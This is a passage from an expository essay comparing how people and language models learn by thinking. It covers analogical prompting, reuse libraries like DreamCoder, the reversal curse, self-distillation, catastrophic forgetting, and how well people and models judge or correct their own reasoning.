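Everyone in the consultants' experiment read the same two cases, so the extra cases alone can't explain the difference. But people asked to describe "key parallels" learned from the request that there were parallels to find. Similarly, students in the fortress experiments read the same story with or without a hint, but the hint gave them the small piece of information they lacked, which was that something they had read was relevant.

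In a pure case of learning by analogy, someone would find the source and see its relevance without help. The consultants partly fit this description because they recalled examples from their own lives, but they had the two written cases to help them search.

Comparison also accounts for some of the benefits of explaining. In *Explanation recruits comparison in a category-learning task* (2019), Edwards, Williams and colleagues used the glorps and drents, the robots whose type could be identified from their feet. People who explained why robots belonged to a type reported making more comparisons than people told to compare pairs, and they were more likely to find the foot rule. Comparing all the members of a type worked better than comparing pairs. In an earlier version, *Effects of explanation and comparison on category learning* (2013), listing similarities and differences between pairs made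 people less likely to discover a rule. Two robots have many features in common, most of which are irrelevant to the rule.

Comparison accounted for only part of the effect of explaining, and it was measured through people's own reports, which may be inaccurate. Zheng and Gentner (2026) directly controlled children's opportunity to compare, in an adaptation of the study in which explaining led five-year-olds to blame red soil for sick carrots. They showed 52 five- and six-year-olds the gardens one at a time and asked all of them to explain why some carrots were sick. During a memory check, they left each garden in view for half the children and removed it for the other half.

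The children who could still see the gardens were much more likely to settle on the soil than those who couldn't (d = 1.67). This comparison comes close to the stricter test that the robot experiments lacked, in which researchers take the examples away. Young children seem to need the examples in front of them to get much of the benefit of thinking. Adults might do better because they can hold more in memory, but the robot experiments didn't test this.

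### Models that write their own examples

Most tests of analogy in language models supply the source, the known case to reason from, as most experiments with people do. In 2024, Michihiro Yasunaga and colleagues introduced analogical prompting, in which the model produces its own sources. They prompt the model to recall a few relevant problems that differ from one another, write out their solutions, and then solve the new problem. Lombrozo reports that three to five examples worked best.

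With GPT-3.5, the gains were modest:

| Prompt | School word problems | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Think step by step | 75.8% | 33.9% |
| Five worked examples written by people | 76.7% | 34.9% |
| Examples written by the model | 77.8% | 37.3% |

Current models do far better on both tests. The earlier result was interesting because the model did slightly better with its own examples than with ones people had written, although it received no new facts about mathematics. Asking the model to recall a similar problem works like Gick and Holyoak's hint, except that the model isn't told where to look.

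But the model may not have used the examples as analogies. Chengwei Qin and colleagues, in *Relevant or Random* (2024), asked models to write irrelevant examples instead. On some tasks these worked as well as relevant ones or better, and on school word problems, random questions about biology raised accuracy by about 4%. Whether the solutions in the examples were correct mattered more than whether the examples were relevant.

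If the model were matching relations between an example and the new problem, a biology question should do little to help with arithmetic. Examples with correct solutions may help in other ways, for instance by leading the model to write careful, complete answers. People seem to need examples that are relevant to the problem. In one of Gick and Holyoak's experiments, ten students read an irrelevant story about identical twins during a break from the tumour problem, and none found the converging solution afterwards.

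The models could already solve most of these word problems, so Qin's result doesn't show that models can't use analogies. Relevance should matter more when a model can't solve a problem without the right example. Researchers could test a model on such problems with relevant examples, irrelevant examples and no examples, matching the two sets of examples in the number and correctness of their worked solutions.

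### Training on how documents relate

Analogical prompting leaves the weights unchanged. Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, the method from 2025 that trains a model on old documents and on new ones based on them, uses comparison to change the weights. The model that writes the new documents learns to do so in two steps:

1. Software represents each document in a collection as a list of numbers and finds pairs of documents whose numbers are close.
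2. A language model that has already trained on the collection learns to write the second document of a pair from the first.

Ordinary training treats documents as if they had nothing to do with one another. Training on pairs teaches the model what tends to carry over from one document to a related one. The developers describe this as learning about an unstated concept c that the documents d₁ and d₂ share:

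P(d₂ | d₁) = Σ P(d₂ | c) × P(c | d₁), summing over possible concepts.

This is the same sum used earlier to explain why intermediate steps help a predictor, with the concept as the intermediate step. To write a good second document, the model has to identify what the first one is about and then write something new about it. This resembles how people form a schema from two stories, but the formula is an interpretation of the method and doesn't show that the model represents such concepts separately.

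The developers tested the method on models with three billion weights, trained on up to a trillion tokens. The comparison model that set the upper limit had access to up to 20 times as many different documents. The method closed up to 60% of the gap to that model, which is impressive because the new documents came from a model trained only on the original collection.

The method is not entirely self-contained, because a separately trained model produced the numbers used to find pairs. The way it pairs documents also limits what kind of analogy the writing model can learn. Documents with similar numbers usually deal with similar subjects, so the software would probably pair two articles on cancer treatment long before it paired either with a military history. People's memory has much the same weakness. The consultants' experiment suggests fixing this by having a model first describe the relations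 in each document without naming its subject, and then pairing the descriptions.

### Libraries of reusable solutions

Programs can also save the general part of a solution for reuse. DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, solved sets of programming problems and then looked for code that its solutions shared. It named each useful piece and added it to a library, so later solutions could use it as a single step. It built a function for finding the largest element of a list from simple list operations, then one for finding the nth largest, and used that to sort a list. It also trained a neural network on problems it made up from the library, to help it choose which pieces to try.

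DreamCoder's library shortens the search for an answer without adding facts about the answer, much like the second table for the ring of names. DreamCoder was still practising with feedback, because it checked its programs against examples with known inputs and outputs.

Voyager, a 2023 agent based on GPT-4, did something similar in Minecraft. It wrote a program for each task, tried it in the game, and stored the programs that worked in a library, each with a description of what it did. For a new task, it retrieved the programs with the most similar descriptions. GPT-4's weights never changed, so Voyager kept what it had learned in the library.

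In 2025, Aniket Didolkar and colleagues had a model review its own mathematical reasoning and turn recurring steps into short, named instructions. With relevant instructions in its context, a model needed up to 46% fewer tokens to reason through a problem, without losing accuracy. The researchers also fine-tuned models on reasoning that followed these instructions, so the models could benefit without having the instructions in context. This process is one of the closer counterparts to a person solving several problems, noticing what the solutions share, and later applying it without looking anything up.

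Models may not be able to write good general instructions whenever they need them. *SkillsBench* (2026) tested agents on tasks from 11 fields, with and without written guides to such tasks. Guides prepared by people raised the success rate by an average of 16 percentage points, but guides that the agents wrote for themselves before starting had no benefit on average. This is compatible with Didolkar's result, because these agents wrote guides from what they already knew, while Didolkar's model drew on problems it had already worked through. Writing a guide may help most when there are several solved cases to compare.

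### Do models overlook what people overlook?

Researchers disagreed for some time about whether language models can transfer relations to unfamiliar material. In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu found that GPT-3 did as well as people or better on several kinds of analogy, including ones made from strings of letters (if abcd becomes abce, what does ijkl become?). Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then changed the order of the alphabet, so that a model couldn't rely on strings it had seen in training. People still did well, but GPT-3 and GPT-4 did much worse. Webb's group replied that the new alphabets also required careful counting, and that GPT-4 matched people when it could run code to count positions.

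In a newer study, *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) recorded 64 people thinking aloud while they played 25 games whose rules they had to discover, and compared them with published records of language models playing the same games. People compared the game to something outside it in 26% of their successful attempts, and models did so in 22% of theirs. One person thought an object was a teleport pipe, like those in Mario games, until the game showed otherwise. A model compared another game to peg solitaire. Language models now come close to the top score on these public games when they have software that helps them remember, plan and model the rules.

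Current models can therefore apply familiar patterns in unfamiliar settings. But these records cover only the analogies that players mentioned, so we can't tell from them how often a player knew something useful and never thought of it, which was the main difficulty for Gick and Holyoak's students. The games also responded to every move, so players could quickly find out that an analogy was wrong.

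Retrieval is harder to test in models than in people. The tumour problem and the fortress story appear together in many psychology textbooks, so a model that gives the converging solution may simply be reproducing it from its training data. Some evidence suggests that models, like people, have trouble retrieving an analogous story, even when it is in their context. *AnaloBench* (2024) asked models to find an analogous story among many others. Larger models had little advantage when the stories were long or the collection was large. Models have since become much better at handling long texts, so this result may no longer hold.

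A story that a model learned in training is different, because the model can't reread it. The model that had learned the names of celebrities' parents rarely gave the celebrity's name when asked who a parent's child was. Much like the students, it had the information but didn't retrieve it when the question was reversed. That failure involved single facts, though, so it doesn't show how often models miss a whole analogous case.

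A direct test would copy the 1980 design. Researchers could invent problems and solutions that appear nowhere else, fine-tune a model on stories about some of them mixed with many irrelevant stories, and then present an analogous problem from another field. Only some prompts would include a hint that a story from training might help. If the hint helped a lot, the model would be failing to retrieve the useful story unprompted, as people do, and training it on comparisons between its own stories might make that story easier to find. If the model failed even with the hint, it might not have stored the story in a usable form.

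## How the results of thinking become lasting knowledge

Consolidation is the process that turns the result of thinking into lasting knowledge. It happens in people without anyone having to arrange it, so they usually remember some of what they work out. A language model's conclusion disappears with its context unless someone saves it or trains the model on it.

### Remembering what you produce yourself

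In 1978, the psychologists Norman Slamecka and Peter Graf gave people pairs of related words. Sometimes people read both words, such as "rapid" and "fast". Other times they saw "rapid" and the letter f, and came up with "fast" themselves. They later remembered the words they had produced better than the words they had read. In 2007, Sharon Bertsch and colleagues pooled 86 studies of this generation effect and found an average benefit of 0.40 standard deviations.

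Producing an answer therefore helps people remember it without extra study. But the participants already knew the word "fast" and its meaning, so they only had to remember that it had appeared in the experiment. Remembering a new conclusion is more demanding. In a 1982 follow-up, McElroy and Slamecka had people produce meaningless strings of letters, and the benefit disappeared. Producing something seems to help when people can connect it with what they know. Someone who has reasoned their way to a conclusion has already made such connections, so the benefit may extend to new conclusions. How long it would last is less clear, since the evidence for delayed benefits of explaining is weak.

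### Replay and sleep

The brain keeps processing an experience after it ends. When a rat rests after running along a track, cells in its hippocampus, a region essential for forming new memories, often fire again in the same order as during the run. Neuroscientists call this replay.

Replay in people can follow an order they never experienced. In 2019, Yunzhe Liu and colleagues taught participants a rule for putting scrambled pictures into their proper order. The next day, they showed the participants new scrambled pictures and recorded their brain activity during rest. The activity patterns for these pictures recurred about 50 milliseconds apart, in the order the rule implied. The participants could already apply the rule to the new pictures, so replay may have rehearsed a conclusion they had drawn earlier. Even then, replay would be a plausible way for people to store the results of thinking.

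Ullrich Wagner and colleagues tested in 2004 whether sleep helps people find a hidden rule. Participants reduced a string of eight digits, all 1, 4 or 9, to a single answer. They compared the first two digits and wrote the same digit if the two matched, or the third possible digit if they didn't. Then they compared that result with the next digit, and continued this way to the end of the string. For example, 1 1 4 4 9 4 9 4 gives 1, 9, 1, 4, 4, 1, 9, so the answer is 9. Nobody told them that the last three results always repeat the three before them in reverse order. The second result is therefore always the answer, and anyone who notices this can stop after two steps.

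After some practice, participants spent eight hours asleep or awake and then returned to the task. Of the 22 who slept, 13 found the shortcut, compared with 5 of 22 in each of two groups that stayed awake. Sleep made no difference to people who had not practised beforehand, so being well rested doesn't explain the result. Sleep may have prepared people to find the shortcut, but they noticed it after they woke, while working on more strings.

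Later studies disagree about when sleep helps, and whether it does:

- Célia Lacaux and colleagues (2021) used the same task with a short rest. The shortcut came to 83% of people who had spent at least 15 seconds in the lightest stage of sleep, 30% of those who stayed awake and 14% of those who slept more deeply.
- Anika Löwe and colleagues (2025) used a different task with 90 people and found nearly the opposite. The deeper sleepers did best, at 86%, compared with 56% of those who stayed awake, and the lightest stage had no reliable benefit.
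- Monika Schönauer and colleagues (2018) gave 77 people classic insight problems and magic tricks to work out. Three hours that included sleep helped no more than three hours awake.

The most direct evidence that replay matters comes from an experiment by Kristin Sanders and colleagues (2019). In the evening, people tried to solve puzzles that each had a different background sound, and the researchers played some of the sounds again while they slept. The next morning, people solved 32% of the unsolved puzzles whose sounds had been replayed and 21% of the other unsolved puzzles. The sounds gave no clue to the solutions, so they probably helped by reactivating memories of the puzzles.

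### One fact and its reverse

A language model in ordinary use has no process for turning the results of its thinking into lasting knowledge. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) compares it to a person with anterograde amnesia, who remembers the distant past and can follow the present conversation but can't form new lasting memories. Training can add new memories, but a model often can't use a fact from training as flexibly as one in its context.

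The best-known example is the reversal curse, the same failure that models showed with celebrities' parents. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne. They included 30 wordings of each fact, always with the description before the name. The model could then supply the name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1% of the time. People also find it harder to recall things backwards, such as the alphabet, but Berglund and colleagues knew of no human failure this complete.

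It helps to see what training on one sentence does. Take "femp are more dangerous than glon", a made-up fact from Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. Training on it reduces this sum:

−log P(femp) − log P(are more dangerous than | femp) − log P(glon | femp are more dangerous than).

To answer the reversed question, the model has to continue "glon are" with "less dangerous than femp". None of the three terms contains the probability of that continuation. The two sentences state the same fact, but training adjusts only predictions of later words from earlier ones.

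If the original sentence is in the context, the model can use it to continue "glon are". It might then give "less" a probability of 0.9, compared with 0.5 without the sentence. If the model writes out the reversed sentence and a developer trains it on that as well, training also improves the probability of "less" after "glon are", which was missing from the training objective before.

Lampinen and colleagues did this on a larger scale with Gemini 1.5 Flash. They tested the model on questions that reversed facts about invented celebrities. It answered almost perfectly with the whole training set in context, but its accuracy was close to zero after ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy after fine-tuning was high when the researchers added inferences that a model had drawn from the training text. Some inferences came from a single sentence. For others, the model had the whole training set in context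 and linked one document to the rest. Training on the inferences also helped with syllogisms, such as concluding that all troff are yomp because all troff are glon and all glon are yomp.

The method helped little when the training text stated only one fact about a category. The model also had outside help. It had no answer key, but the researchers included examples of reversals in its instructions for single sentences, which showed it what kind of conclusion to draw. The researchers relate the result to Lombrozo's idea of accessibility.

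A model that can answer in both directions may still not have a single flexible memory of the fact. Another remedy hides part of a sentence and trains the model to restore it, so that it sometimes has to predict "femp" from the rest. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that this method raised a four-billion-weight model's accuracy on reversed celebrity facts to 45%, but that accuracy fell to zero if training never hid the first item. The model's internal activity for a fact remained very different from its activity for the reverse, and a simple classifier couldn't tell such pairs from pairs of unrelated facts. The model therefore seems to have stored two separate entries, much like the ring learner with its two tables, although the results don't rule out a more complicated link between them.

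Models can partly overcome the reversal curse. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, raised a one-billion-weight model to 50% on reversed questions by changing its training data. Larger models can also compensate by reasoning before they answer. According to *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), this improved GPT-5's recall by 19 percentage points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones. For 10% to 20% of facts, leading models had stored the information but could retrieve it only by reasoning each time.

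### Self-distillation as consolidation

One way to store a conclusion is to write it out and train the model on the text. Self-distillation instead trains the model on probabilities. The same model acts as a teacher, which is given the question x and extra context c, such as an article or a worked solution, and as a student, which is given only x. Training changes the student until its predictions match the teacher's, so that it no longer needs c.

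In the usual version, the student writes an answer y. The loss is the average, over such answers, of

Σ D( P(next word | x, y so far) ‖ P(next word | x, c, y so far) ), summing over the words of y.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities p is from another set q:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p × log₂(p / q).

In the example of femp and glon, let c be the original sentence. The student gives "less" and "more" 0.5 each, and the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.1), or about 0.74 bits. After training moves the student to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence falls to about 0.06 bits. It reaches zero when the student's predictions without the sentence match the teacher's predictions with it, and it does not depend on whether the sentence is true.

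Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, derived their method from this loss but got better results by swapping p and q. They tested a seven-billion-weight model on Wikipedia articles about natural disasters that happened after its original training. Some questions asked for a fact directly, while others were indirect, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025.

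| How the model got the information | Direct questions, every detail right | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Training on questions and answers about them | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| The right article in context, with no training | 91% | 100% |

Self-distillation transferred nearly everything the model could do with the article in front of it. But it depends on a capable teacher. On chemistry questions, it scored lower than ordinary fine-tuning with a three-billion-weight model, but 4 points higher with seven billion weights and 7 points higher with fourteen billion. It took about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, and the student sometimes picked up the teacher's habits, such as opening answers with "Based on the text..." when it had been given no text.

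The extra context in this experiment came from other people, so the model was storing testimony. To store the results of its own thinking, the model has to work out c itself.

### Storing the model's own reasoning

*Masked Self-Distillation* (Kalwar, Palod and colleagues, 2026) used the model's own chain of thought as the extra context. The model first reasoned through a problem. The teacher was then given some or all of this reasoning, while the student was given only the problem and had to learn to answer as if it had already done the thinking.

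The test problems were new, so the model had to acquire a skill and couldn't just store answers. This is a little like switching from imagining each gear to using the rule. On school word problems, a model with four billion weights got 86% right with brief answers and 94% after reasoning at length. When the teacher had all the reasoning, the trained model got about 92% right with roughly an eighth as much text as the long reasoning.

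Graph colouring was harder to compress. The task is to colour each point in a network, using only a few colours, so that no two connected points match. The model solved 29% of these problems without long reasoning and 92% with it. After it was trained to skip the reasoning completely, it solved only 12%. But when the teacher had 30% to 70% of the reasoning, the trained model scored 4 to 5 percentage points higher than it had with full reasoning before training, and it wrote less. Some tasks seem to need intermediate steps however much a model has practised, as long division does for most people.

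This is close to a pure case of learning by thinking, except that the researchers kept only problems that the teacher had solved correctly.

Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation*, found a further limit. They took mathematics problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts, and gave the teacher context that helped it solve some of them. The student hardly improved when it trained on its own attempts, but improved substantially when it trained on answers the teacher had written. When the student writes the answer, the teacher can only give feedback on what the student has already written. In a related test with invented facts, longer answers took longer to learn, because the student had to produce the beginning before it could learn the rest.

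The usual version of self-distillation is best at making a model more reliable at what it can already do some of the time. Conclusions the model reached only once, after a lot of reasoning, are the hardest to store this way, though they may be the ones most worth keeping.

### Forgetting earlier abilities

Learning a new card game doesn't usually make a person worse at chess. But neural networks often lose old abilities as they learn new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, because they use the same weights for both.

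Self-distillation can reduce forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues trained one model on chemistry questions, software tool use and medical reasoning, one after another. With ordinary fine-tuning, each skill declined once training on the next began, but with self-distillation the model largely kept all three. Talaei, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization*, found more forgetting in a test with chemistry questions. The model's average score on six general tests fell by 4.5 points when it trained on its own answers and by 6.6 when it trained on the teacher's. In their own method, the student writes most of the answer, and the teacher supplies a word only where the two strongly disagree. This reduced the loss to 1.4 points, and the model also learned the chemistry better.

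Uemura and Suzuki (2026), in *Learning without Overwriting*, explain mathematically why self-distillation forgets less. They treat reasoning as a route through a network of possible steps. Ordinary fine-tuning on a correct route changes the model's choices at every step along it, including routine steps that other tasks also use. In their version of self-distillation, a hint names only the few difficult steps, and training changes only the choices at those points. The proof assumes that tasks conflict only over the routine steps. It also implies that a method that leaves most of the model unchanged will leave some of its old mistakes uncorrected.

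Forgetting less can also mean learning less. Kalwar and colleagues compared two ways of training a model to colour graphs with no reasoning at all. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy to 89% on graphs like those in training, but it then got no school word problems right. Self-distillation preserved its accuracy on word problems, at 87%, but left it solving only about 12% of the graphs. Neither gave the model the new ability and kept the old one. (Self-distillation can also make reasoning worse or answers less varied, which is a separate problem.)

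### Is it sleep?

A 1995 theory from James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly supports the comparison with sleep. They argued that the brain has two learning systems because of catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old. The hippocampus learns quickly from single events, while the cortex learns slowly, and replay prevents overwriting by mixing new memories with old ones. They based this partly on how artificial neural networks fail, so brains and models seem to face the same problem.

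Behrouz and colleagues give a model a version of both systems by updating some of its weights often and others rarely. Before the fast weights change, the method adds a few new weights to a slower part of the model and trains only those to preserve what the model could do. The researchers compare this stage to deep sleep. In a "dreaming" stage, which they compare to REM sleep, the model writes new training texts about what it has read and is rewarded for useful ones, as in SEAL.

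| | Sleep in people | Behrouz and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | Time awake and the body clock | A set number of updates |
| Material | Recent memories, sometimes in a new order | Text that the model writes |
| Direction of transfer | From the hippocampus to the cortex | From fast weights to new, slower ones |
| What selects the material | Only partly known | Effects on training and scores on a task |

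The last row matters most for learning by thinking. An external test determines the rewards for the model's dreams, while a sleeping person gets no such feedback. Much of the benefit seems to come from this test. On questions about a passage it had read, the model got 48.9% right after the full procedure and 35.7% without dreaming. SEAL alone reached 46.7% in the same comparison.

While the model writes its dreams, the method switches on a randomly chosen, normally inactive part of the network to imitate the way dreams combine unrelated memories. Without this feature, the model still got 48.0% right, so the feature added less than one percentage point.

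## Telling sound conclusions from unsound ones without new evidence

Memory and fine-tuning store false conclusions as readily as true ones. Someone who draws ten conclusions may therefore be worse off than before, unless they can tell which ones to keep. Without an answer key, they have to judge their conclusions with the same knowledge and habits that produced them.

### How well people judge their own arguments

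Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, compared how people treat their own arguments and other people's. They gave 237 American adults five short logic problems. In a typical problem of this kind, a shop sells apples, none of which are organic, and it follows that some of the fruit in the shop isn't organic. Participants chose one of five answers to each problem and wrote an argument for it. They then saw the problems again, each with an answer and an argument that supposedly came from another participant, and could change their own answer. For one problem, the researchers presented the participant's own argument as someone else's and pretended that the participant had given a different answer.

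Just under half the participants said afterwards that they hadn't noticed. They rejected their arguments 66% of the time when those arguments supported a wrong answer, and 41% of the time when they supported the right one. In a second experiment with 174 people, the figures were 69% and 43%.

Lombrozo cites the finding that people reject about two thirds of their own invalid reasoning as an example of how reasoning can correct mistakes. But people also rejected two fifths of their valid reasoning. In the first experiment, those who missed the trick accepted 26 arguments for right answers and 22 for wrong ones. So 54% of the arguments they accepted supported the right answer, a modest improvement over 41% among the arguments they had written.

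The participants also had help, because the researchers told everyone who had answered wrongly that they had originally chosen what was in fact the right answer. To reject the bad argument, they only had to stick with that answer, whereas someone thinking alone would have to come up with it. Discover Magazine's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* also questions the result because the main analysis left out people who noticed the trick, and they tended to be better at the logic problems. Some of those who remained may not have been paying attention.

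The second experiment also shows how people treat arguments they know are their own. Participants gave a quick answer, then wrote an argument for it and could change the answer. They changed 13% of their right answers and 17% of their wrong ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Writing an argument therefore did not measurably help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

Trouche and colleagues relate this to the theory that reasoning is best suited to arguing with other people. In a conversation, it often makes sense to start with a weak argument and improve it if the other person objects. Someone thinking alone also starts with a weak argument, but has no one whose objections would prompt them to improve it.

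*The effect of self-assessment on academic performance and the role of explicitness* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2021) found a similar pattern when it pooled 26 studies in which university students assessed their own work. The students' performance improved by g = 0.66 when teachers, peers or others also gave feedback on the work, and by 0.21 when no one else did. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller effect runs from −0.07 to 0.50, so self-assessment without outside feedback may have had no benefit.

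Feedback helps students whether or not they assess themselves, so some of the larger figure is probably due to the feedback. The studies also differed in other ways. Still, 0.21 is well below the 0.55 that the 2018 meta-analysis found for explaining without feedback. The two figures come from different students and tasks, but they suggest that people may be better at learning from thinking than at judging the results.

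### When thinking misleads people

Sometimes thinking makes beliefs less accurate. In 1996, Maryanne Garry and colleagues asked people how likely it was that various things had happened to them as children. Two weeks later, participants imagined some of these events, such as tripping and breaking a window with their hand, and rated all the events again. Of those who imagined breaking the window, 24% became more confident that it had happened, compared with 12% of those who didn't imagine it. Psychologists call this imagination inflation.

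Perhaps some of these people had remembered a real accident. Lyn Goff and Henry Roediger avoided this problem in 1998 by watching whether people performed certain actions, such as breaking a toothpick. The more often people later imagined an action, the more likely they were to say they had done it when they hadn't. This is a serious problem for anyone who checks a conclusion against memory, as Clement's mathematician did when he recalled how real springs stretch, because repeatedly imagining something can change the memory of it.

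Thinking about an opinion can also make it more extreme. In experiments from the 1970s, Abraham Tesser and colleagues introduced people to a likeable or an unpleasant partner, then let some of them think about the partner and distracted the others. Those who had time to think liked the likeable partner more and the unpleasant one less than the distracted participants did, although they had learned nothing new about the partner. Tesser argued that people mostly think of things that fit the opinion they already have. Each new thought then feels like further support for the opinion, even though it came from that opinion.

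A third problem is that describing something hard to put into words can make people worse at recognizing it, an effect known as verbal overshadowing. In 1990, Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a film of a bank robbery. Some of them then spent five minutes describing the robber's face, while the others did something unrelated. Of those who had described the face, 38% picked the robber out of a set of photographs, compared with 64% of the others. Many laboratories repeated the experiment in 2014 and found that the effect is real but depends a lot on timing. Describing the face just before the test lowered correct choices by 16 percentage points, while describing it straight after the film lowered them by only 4.

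### Where chains of thought hurt language models

Language models do nearly all their explicit reasoning in words, so they might have similar trouble. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested models with and without a chain of thought on six tasks on which psychologists had found that people do worse when they deliberate. On three of the tasks, reasoning clearly hurt the models' performance too.

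The first used made-up "words" whose letters followed a hidden set of rules. The models saw 15 examples and had to judge whether a new word followed the same rules. People often do this well without being able to say how, and trying to put the rules into words can make them worse. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87.5% when it answered directly to 64.4% when it reasoned first. Guessing would give 50%. On a smaller set of these problems, OpenAI's o1-preview, which always reasons before answering, got 57.7%, compared with 94.0% for GPT-4o answering directly. (They are different models, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap.)

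The second task was recognising faces. All six models did worse when they reasoned first, though for one the difference could have been due to chance. GPT-4o fell from 64.0% to 51.2%.

The third task was the vehicle-sorting one, where exceptions to a pattern had slowed down people who explained. Each vehicle's number plate identified it, so the models could get everything right by matching plates to earlier answers. GPT-4o managed this in about 3 rounds when it answered directly, but needed 12.5 on average when it reasoned. With reasoning, its accuracy stuck at about 80%, the share of vehicles that fitted the misleading pattern, even though all the right answers were in its context. When Liu and colleagues told the models to match the plates, reasoning no longer hurt. Reasoning had made GPT-4o keep looking for a general rule when it only needed to look up the plates.

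The other three tasks gave mixed results. People get worse at spotting a contradiction after trying to explain how both statements could be true. With reasoning, GPT-4o improved from 53% to 94% on one set of statements, perhaps because its training text contained a lot of formal logic. On a version of the tilted-glasses problem, reasoning made no reliable difference, because the models had no sense of movement for it to interfere with. Reasoning mostly helped models choose the best of four flats from a long list of features, which they could reread and people couldn't. The human result for this last task is doubtful, because a large replication in 2015 found no disadvantage to deliberating.

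Liu and colleagues also checked their results against 378 earlier comparisons of answers with and without a chain of thought. They drew random sets of 50 from these, and only 11 sets in 100,000 contained as many cases where reasoning hurt as their own results did. Human failures therefore seem to be a useful but imperfect guide to where models will fail.

These models are old, but some newer ones still have the problem. According to *SyntaxBench* (2026), a test of tasks that involve individual letters, Qwen3.6-27B can do worse when it reasons first, while Gemma4-31B does about equally well either way. *BrainBench* (2026) reports that longer reasoning helped a model work out what people meant in social situations, but sometimes led it to abandon a correct first answer to trick questions about wording or everyday physics. But *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) found little evidence that too much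 reasoning makes Qwen3 models less accurate on most kinds of question. So reasoning is usually worth doing, and the exceptions depend on the task and the model.

### What a filter can add

A model can learn from its own conclusions even when some are wrong, as long as something removes enough of the wrong ones before training. Suppose a model writes 100 answers and 60 are right. A judge that passes 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones keeps 54 right answers and 12 wrong ones, so 82% of what remains is right. If the judge instead passes 90% of the wrong answers too, it keeps 36 of them, and the share of right answers stays at 60%.

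The result depends on how many times more likely the judge is to pass a right answer than a wrong one. For the first judge this ratio is 3, so the odds that an answer is right go from 60:40 to 180:40 once the judge passes it.

| Right answers the judge passes | Wrong answers the judge passes | Share right after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 82% |
| 59% | 34% | 72% |
| 90% | 90% | 60% |
| 30% | 90% | 33% |

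The second row uses the rates at which participants in Trouche's first experiment accepted their own arguments when they thought the arguments were someone else's. The last row shows a judge that is worse than having no judge, such as one that prefers confident nonsense to careful answers.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call this improvement the generation–verification gap. If J is the average score of a model's answers, then

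gap = J(answers after filtering or reweighting) − J(all answers).

The gap is 22 percentage points in the first row of the table and zero in the third. In self-improvement, the same model writes and judges the answers. Training can then bring the model's ordinary answers close to the standard of the filtered ones, so one round of training can improve them by roughly the size of the gap.

A model can have a positive gap because checking an answer is often easier than finding it, as with a sudoku. This doesn't help with plain facts, since someone who doesn't know the capital of Mongolia can't mark other people's answers either. Song's results fit this explanation. On mathematics problems, the smallest models had no positive gap under nearly every way of judging, even though they got some answers right. Among larger models, the gap relative to the room left for improvement grew with training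 compute, at least when the judge wrote out its reasons and gave a score. But most models couldn't improve themselves on questions that required retrieving facts.

Song and colleagues also found that the gap shrinks to zero after a few rounds in both large and small models. The example of 100 answers shows why this could happen. If the 12 wrong answers got through by chance, a second check by the same judge would remove most of them, and about 93% of the remaining answers would be right. If they got through because the model consistently judges them correct, the judge will pass them every time. Each round therefore removes mistakes the model can detect and leaves a growing proportion that it can't.

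Han and colleagues identify how models and people check their reasoning as one of the main differences between them. In a model, the same system produces the reasoning and monitors it. People have brain systems for control that help check what their imagination produces, and they keep checking their thoughts against perception and other people's views. The difference may be smaller than this suggests, since Trouche's participants were poor at checking arguments they knew were their own.

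A model's own judgement can still be useful for training. Pan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Generated Responses*, trained models on their own attempts at 30,000 questions, without showing them any reference answers. A frozen copy of the original model rated each attempt from 1 to 5. Attempts counted for more in training if the copy was confident they were good, and also if the model had been unsure while writing them. Average accuracy on 11 tests of reasoning rose from 61.6% to 70.5% for a model with four billion weights, but only from 74.6% to 76.7% for one with eight billion.

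To check the judge's ratings, Pan and colleagues compared 200 of them with ratings from a much stronger model. The judge's scores alone accounted for 21% of the variation in the stronger model's ratings. Adding the judge's confidence raised this to 59%, so its confidence was more informative than its scores. But the stronger model's ratings could also be wrong, so the comparison shows only how closely the two models agreed.

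### Asking a model to correct itself

A judge can also try to repair an answer instead of just accepting or rejecting it. In 2023 and 2024, several research groups reported that models could improve their answers by criticising and rewriting them. Jie Huang and colleagues showed in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2024) that some of these results depended on an answer key. The earlier groups had stopped the revisions once the model's answer matched the key, so the model could not change a right answer to a wrong one. Random guessing would also eventually get every multiple-choice question right under this procedure.

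When Huang's group removed the answer key, two rounds of self-criticism and revision lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on school word problems from 75.9% to 74.7% and GPT-4's from 95.5% to 89.0%. GPT-3.5 changed 7.6% of its answers from wrong to right and 8.8% from right to wrong. The decline was partly due to the prompts, because asking a model to find the problems with its answer implies that there are some.

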